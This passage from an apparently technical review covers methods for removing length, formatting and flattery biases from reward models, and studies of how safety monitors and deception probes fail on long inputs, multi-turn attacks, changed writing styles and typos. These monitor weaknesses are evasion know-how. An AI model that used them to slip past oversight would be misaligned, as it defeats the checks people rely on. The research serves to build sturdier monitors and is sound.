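Other tests don't consistently favour either version. In one set, the language models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, a measure of bias (zero means none) fell from 18.9 to 6.9 with the unconditional penalty and to 0.5 with the conditional one. For film reviews, the conditional penalty again left the least bias, but it lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional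 penalty raised it to 88%. Some of the reduction in bias with the conditional penalty may have come from the classifier moving closer to guessing, as in the levelling down described earlier. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the average bias score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one.

### Comparing answers to the same question

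Li and colleagues avoid the loophole by comparing the two answers to one question. Their method, DIR, trains a small network q to predict whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The network receives only h, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The penalty is

average over i of log q(b_i | h_i) − average over i and j of log q(b_j | h_i),

where b_i records whether the chosen answer in pair i is longer, and j runs over all the pairs in the batch. If h carries no information about length, q predicts a pair's own label no better than another pair's, and the penalty is zero. If q gives the true probabilities, the penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between h and b. A poor q can make it too low, which is the same weakness that adversaries have.

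In the training data for the length test, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, but an ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on a separate benchmark. DIR lowered this to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods tested but still substantial. A linear relationship with length therefore accounts for 22% of the variance in scores with DIR, compared with 28% for the ordinary model.

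A language model trained by reinforcement learning with DIR's rewards gave answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. It averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. Another language model, used as a judge, chose the DIR-trained model's answers over the baseline's in 54.3% of cases.

DIR worked better on formatting. The share of comparisons won by bold answers fell from 89.0% to 51.2%, and the share won by answers in list form fell from 92.5% to 52.0%. Removing the falsely labelled pairs worked about as well against these biases, but scores fell on all four parts of a general benchmark for reward models, which is surprising because those pairs made up only about 2% of the data.

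To test flattery, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the training pairs, placing it on the chosen answer in 70% of those. They then put the phrase on the worse answer in test pairs. The ordinary reward model still chose the better answer 82.6% of the time, compared with 88.6% for DIR. Combining the penalties for length and flattery made each somewhat less effective. Accuracy on the flattery test was 84.4%, and the correlation with length was 0.445, compared with 0.424 for the length penalty alone.

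### Splitting the representation

The method of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, doesn't need anyone to name the nuisance. It splits the reward model's internal representation into two vectors, one meant for quality and one for everything else:

1. The reward is a linear function of the quality vector alone.
2. An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the other vector, and a gradient reversal layer removes the information that helps it.
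3. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both vectors, so that neither can simply discard what the other lacks.
4. Two further penalties limit how much information each vector carries.

It isn't obvious why this should make the reward insensitive to length. If length helps predict people's choices in the training data, the adversary pushes it out of the second vector, and the quality vector then has to encode it for the decoder. Yang and colleagues prove that the right split can be recovered if the data come from varied environments and the quality vector has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss has no term that enforces this.

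The method still did well in the paper's tests, in which correct maths solutions were sorted into bins by length and the average reward was calculated for each bin. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, a 2024 method with separate outputs for quality and length that discards the length output before reinforcement learning. CausalRM's figure rose to 0.13 without its adversary. Because all the solutions were correct, differences between the bins can't come from correctness. But the bins mixed solutions to different problems, so the loophole described above applies to this measure too.

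Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one to check that the reward model still responded to quality. The score fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM and in 65.0% with the ordinary reward model. Reinforcement learning with CausalRM raised accuracy on the maths problems to 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best earlier method tested.

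The test of flattery used the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which isn't flattering. After training on data in which the phrase mostly accompanied the chosen answer, the ordinary reward model was right in 59.2% of comparisons, the model trained with the MMD penalty in 67.1%, and CausalRM in 70.6%.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) also split the representation in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, but they record the nuisance and require one part to be independent of it. The reward model uses only this part. They prove that this part can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the nuisance takes at least two values and changes the probability of every event that depends on the spurious factors.

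A second theorem covers unrecorded nuisances. It uses several raters and keeps only the factors that influence all of them. This removes a bias that some raters don't share, but if every rater favours long answers, length is kept as if it were part of quality.

Ng and colleagues varied how often "Yes, you are right." accompanied the correct answer in the test data and reported each method's lowest accuracy. It was 63% for their method, 54% for the MMD penalty, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The reward models were small, and 63% is not far above guessing.

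The four studies differ in how far they tested the language models trained with these rewards:

| Method | What was tested on the reward model | What was tested on the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty | Ranking by length | Stock phrase, topic bias, discrimination, win rate |
| DIR | Length, stock phrase, formatting | Answer length, benchmark scores, win rate |
| CausalRM | Length, stock phrase | Maths accuracy, win rate |
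| Ng and colleagues | Stock phrase, topic bias | Nothing |

Only Wang and colleagues looked for flattery in the language model's own answers. The improvements in accuracy and win rate are useful, but they don't show how much the answers still depend on the nuisance variable.

### When length reflects quality

A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful detail. Suppose that half of long answers and a fifth of short ones are thorough, and that thorough answers deserve a reward of 1 and all others 0. The average reward should then be 0.5 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones. Deducting 0.3 from every long answer would equalise the averages, but a thorough long answer would then get only 0.7. The language model could raise the average reward for such answers from 0.7 to 0.75 by shortening them, even if a quarter of them stopped being thorough.

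Li and colleagues tried deducting 0.001 from the reward for each token during reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 83.9% to 76.0%, probably because writing out steps uses more tokens but helps the language model reach the right answer. With DIR, accuracy was 84.8%.

The unconditional MMD penalty requires the same distribution of scores at every length, so it can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Li and colleagues warn that matching distributions this way can distort the rewards. The conditional version is less strict because it lets long answers score higher overall if people choose them more often. But people may have chosen them because of their length, so the conditional version can preserve some of the bias.

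The method of Ng and colleagues discards every factor that depends on the recorded nuisance, including useful detail if it correlates with length. ODIN has a similar problem to the extent that training makes its quality score uncorrelated with length. DIR keeps some of the link between reward and length, but only because its penalty is incomplete, and a larger λ would remove useful detail along with the bias. CausalRM can keep useful detail because it doesn't target length, but for the same reason it can keep a preference for padding. One could also let reward follow a fixed trend with length, as physicists do with mass, but someone would have to decide how much reward a longer answer deserves.

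Changing the training data is a more direct way to separate the two. Crome, a method from 2025, adds generated examples meant to teach the reward model to distinguish quality from style. For example, a developer could add pairs in which one answer is padded and label them as ties, along with pairs of equal length in which only one answer contains an important fact. These pairs would give the reward model evidence that it should reward important content but not length itself. This approach depends on developers being able to change one property of an answer without changing others. Software can add bold type or a flattering phrase and leave the content intact, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is very hard to turn a 100-token answer into the 50-token answer that would otherwise have been written.

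## Do classifiers that monitor language models perform uniformly?

Developers use reward models while training a language model and monitors after deploying it. Monitors are classifiers that flag harmful requests, harmful answers or signs of deception. A monitor usually has one threshold for all its inputs, from one-line questions to entire code repositories, so anything that shifts its scores changes its error rates.

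Some monitors classify text. A developer can train one, or prompt an existing language model to judge whether a text is harmful. Other monitors, called probes, are small classifiers that take the monitored model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token as it processes a text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. The monitored model already computes its activations, so a probe adds very little computation. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) were about as accurate as prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

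### Long inputs and conversations

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because training on long inputs cost 22 times as much. For the test, they placed short requests before, after or between pieces of public code, which produced inputs of up to about a million tokens. Each probe had a single threshold, which they chose without using any long inputs. The table shows how often some of the monitors missed attacks or raised false alarms on ordinary coding requests:

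| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
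| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Averaging token scores fails on long inputs because harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token request next to 100 tokens of code averages 2. Next to 900,000 tokens of code, it averages −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

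Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but it gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm, as the passage-by-passage filter in the first section does. One version of this probe added up 20 such maxima, and its false alarm rate on long inputs reached 82.1%.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe for further tests that computes a weighted average in every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single odd token is less likely to cause an alarm. An attention probe trained on long inputs did about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took more computing resources.

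Conversations remained difficult even though the probes had trained on them. This is partly because the multi-turn attacks start innocently and become harmful only after several turns. The long attacks also used different requests from the short ones, so some of the differences between columns may reflect how hard the cases were. Case difficulty can't explain the differences between probes on the same attacks, such as 99.1% versus 3.0%.

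The prompted models did not perform uniformly either. Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. Topic affected false alarms more than length did. Flash raised false alarms on 0.3% of short coding requests, but on 14.1% of short harmless questions about security and 19.7% of harmless conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of all cases, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. It helps only when the probe's wrong score is close enough to the threshold to count as uncertain. The averaging probe in the example would give the long attack nearly the same score as plain code, so it would never pass the attack to Flash.

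### What deception probes detect

Developers usually get training examples for a deception probe by instructing a model to lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They trained a probe to identify from the model's activations which instruction preceded a statement. They excluded the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply classify whether the statement was true.

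Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes, varying the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer of the network and the tokens used. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a second, larger model, the wording explained 71.0%. These figures suggest that probes trained in nearly the same way can detect quite different things. They don't measure how performance varies in deployment, because developers choose the wording during training.

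Performance also depended on the type of deception. With a standard pair of instructions, AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset in which the model was told to lie, but 0.374 on one in which it lied under pressure about facts it knew. Deceptive answers in the second dataset therefore tended to score lower than honest ones. The average across ten datasets was 0.689. Choosing one better probe on validation data raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues used the test labels to choose, so this is an upper limit rather than a result a developer could expect.

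Writing style can have an even larger effect. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish honest answers to factual questions from deliberately false ones in four sizes of the Gemma 3 model. On new answers in the usual style, AUROC was at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight other styles, such as pirate talk, academic prose and sarcasm, without retraining the probes. Average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for 4 billion, 0.61 for 12 billion and 0.49 for 27 billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues the probes had learned.

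Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. In the largest model, average AUROC on these unseen styles rose from 0.485 to 0.983. Most of this improvement seems to have come from moving the probe from layer 27 of the network to layer 34, which Kumar had also done. A probe at layer 34 scored 0.921 on the same four styles without any added training examples, so the varied training styles account for the much smaller but still useful rise from 0.921 to 0.983.

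These probes may also be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes distinguished these cases from honest answers as well as they distinguished actual lies from honest answers. A probe that works in every style could still fail when a model lies without being told to.

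Stacey and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters, in a study of over 2,000 probes that predict whether an answer is correct. On their scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on short answers and a last-layer probe scored 0.54 when the training data came from the same source as the test data. When the training data came from other datasets, including similar tasks, the scores were 0.46 and 0.26. The gap between the layers grew from 0.09 to 0.20, so a developer who tests probes only on data from the training source can underestimate how much the choice of layer matters.

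The probability that the language model assigned to its own answer did better in that test, scoring 0.57 on short answers. This measure needs no training, so a change in training data cannot lower its score. On long answers, however, it did no better than chance, while the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.03.

### Ordinary typos

Language models usually understand messages with typos. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), from the security company Zenity, tested in *Latent Undertow* whether probes also handle typos. They trained a linear probe on about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets to detect malicious ones, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. They then changed about three characters per message, for example by replacing a letter in the last word with its neighbour on the keyboard or a question mark with a full stop.

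On mistyped messages, the probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. But its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious prompts. The threshold had been reset to give a 1% false positive rate on the mistyped messages, which means the typos had changed the order of the scores near the threshold, not just shifted them.

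The damage was so large because the typos were close to the token that the probe used. A typo changes the direction of the activation at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About 10 tokens later, less than 15% of this change remains. David and colleagues therefore compared probes that use different parts of the message, first with typos near the end and then with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost, again at a false positive rate of 1%:

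| What the probe uses | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over all tokens, after a small network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Weighted average over all tokens (attention) | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Every probe did worse when typos were spread throughout the message. The plain average did worst because it gives damaged positions the same weight as the rest, while the other two full-message probes can give them less. Using a larger network on the last token alone did not help, and that probe lost 12.5 points when the typos were near the end.

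Two methods improve the last-token probe without changing its design. Training it on messages with random typos raised detection on the mistyped messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. Adding about 30 fixed tokens after each message worked better. The activation is taken at the end of these tokens, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded, and the tokens are discarded before the model replies. Detection was 98.7% with typos and 99.3% without, and the developer doesn't have to guess which mistakes people will make.

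New kinds of prompts were still a bigger problem than typos. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the last-token probe detected an average of only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, even without typos. The average covers the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. The fixed tokens raised the average to 47.2%.

### Penalties on toxicity classifiers

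In 2020, Adragna, Creager and colleagues, in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tried IRM on the detection of toxic comments. The spurious correlation was between toxicity and mentions of a demographic group. Whether a comment mentioned the group matched its toxicity label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Half the comments in each environment were toxic, and half mentioned the group. The classifier was linear and used sentence representations from a pretrained language model. The table shows its accuracy for four groups:

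| Group mentioned | Ordinary, correlation holds | IRM, correlation holds | Ordinary, correlation reversed | IRM, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

After the reversal, IRM gained 5 to 10 points for three of the four groups and nothing for the other. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier that completely ignored the spurious correlation could reach about 80%, so IRM achieved at most a third of the possible improvement. IRM also made error rates more equal between comments that mentioned the group and comments that did not.

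IRM relied partly on comment length, as one would expect from how Adragna and colleagues built the environments. They varied the link between toxicity and group mentions but not the link between toxicity and length, so the training data gave no evidence that length was unreliable. A classifier that relies on length could fail on a website where toxic comments are longer or shorter than usual.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, studied a filter that chooses a non-toxic answer from several candidates. The kind of text the filter classifies depends on the user's prompt, so they treat each prompt as creating a new environment. For example, toxic posts on a forum might contain more grammatical errors than other posts. A filter trained on that forum's posts could learn to use correct grammar as a sign that text is non-toxic,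 and then approve toxic answers from a language model that never makes such errors.

If a dataset has no environment labels, such as the website each text came from, Zheng and colleagues propose constructing environments in three steps:

1. Corrupt each text so that its real connection to toxicity disappears, for example by shuffling its words.
2. Train a classifier to predict toxicity from the corrupted texts. It can then use only spurious correlations.
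3. Group the original texts by this classifier's scores, and use each group as an environment.

The first step is the hardest because an insult remains recognisable when the words around it are reordered, so the classifier in the second step could learn real signs of toxicity. The groups would then differ in toxicity, and penalising differences between them could make the filter rely less on those signs.

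Zheng and colleagues tested the approach by training BERT on comments from a news platform. In a test with an artificial spurious feature, the penalty on unequal risks made the classifier less sensitive to changes in the link between that feature and toxicity. On real data, they also tried MMD and CORAL, and they concluded that such penalties have potential for this kind of filter. However, Koh and colleagues attributed the gains of IRM and CORAL on toxic comments mostly to extra sampling from small groups.

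These experiments used text classifiers, so they give only indirect evidence about probes. Adragna and colleagues' classifier is the closer match because it was also linear and used another network's fixed representations, although that network was not the model whose behaviour a monitor would have to judge.

### Limiting what a probe can use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restrict a probe to directions that seem likely to remain useful in new conditions. They start from the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each of the first 100 components, a language model describes how the eight training examples with the highest values differ from the eight with the lowest, and rates how well this difference would carry over to other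 kinds of deception. They then train the probe on only the 19 highest-rated components.

They trained on role-playing scenarios and tested on reports in which a model might hide insider trading. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. Selecting components using labelled test data gave 0.929 and 0.832 respectively, so the language model had not chosen the best components. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set.

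This method relies on a language model, rather than several environments or data from the new task, to identify which patterns are superficial. Yoo and Skapars tested it on one model and one training dataset, so it's unclear how often the language model will identify these patterns correctly.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, change the form of the activations instead. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each new case by its angle to every anchor:

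rᵢ = arccos( u·aᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖aᵢ‖) ),

where u contains the activations of all layers for the new case and aᵢ contains the same for anchor i. The probe receives 300 or 600 such angles. Their main purpose is to let developers move a probe from one language model to another, whose activations have different coordinates.

Bakker and Louizos also tested the anchored probes on new data from the same language model. For predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, the anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.753 on new problems, compared with 0.630 for a standard probe. On trivia questions, the gains reached 13 points. But for detecting unsafe answers, the anchored probes averaged 0.779 and the standard probes 0.783, possibly because anchors from curated prompts do not cover real conversations well. Bakker and Louizos found that the real conversations were farther from the anchors. Angles also offer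 no obvious protection against typos, since typos change the direction of an activation and leave its length about the same.

Anchor Invariance Regularization, a method from May 2026, has a similar name, but it penalises the language model's own behaviour rather than training a monitor.

### A separate probe for each verdict

Another option is to use different classifiers for different cases. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds two linear probes to an existing safety classifier without changing the classifier itself. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict missed something harmful, and the other estimates the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

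Evidence of harm suggests that a "safe" verdict is wrong but that an "unsafe" verdict is right, so a single linear probe with one conversion from scores to probabilities cannot represent both cases. In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, using a separate probe for each verdict improved agreement with the developer's safety policy by 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points over a shared probe. Also calibrating each probe's probabilities separately changed the result by less than 0.03 points.

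The complete system raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations. The weakest classifier improved the most, from 78.7% to 92.0%. The system caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the original classifiers had missed. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of safe exchanges blocked, fell by as much as 5.3 points or rose by as much as 7.0 points, depending on the combination.

Dividing cases by verdict doesn't equalise error rates across lengths, languages or topics, because each probe still handles all of them together.

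The probes' estimates can also warn developers that conditions have changed. Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and gradually added them to simulated traffic. An alarm based on the estimates detected every category without using labels, typically when the category made up about 11.5% of the traffic. After an alarm, retraining the probes on newly labelled cases, within a fixed labelling budget, restored performance to within a set tolerance in 79 of 100 simulated episodes. The alarm can miss a change that causes more errors without affecting the estimates, so developers would still need to label a sample of the traffic from time to time.
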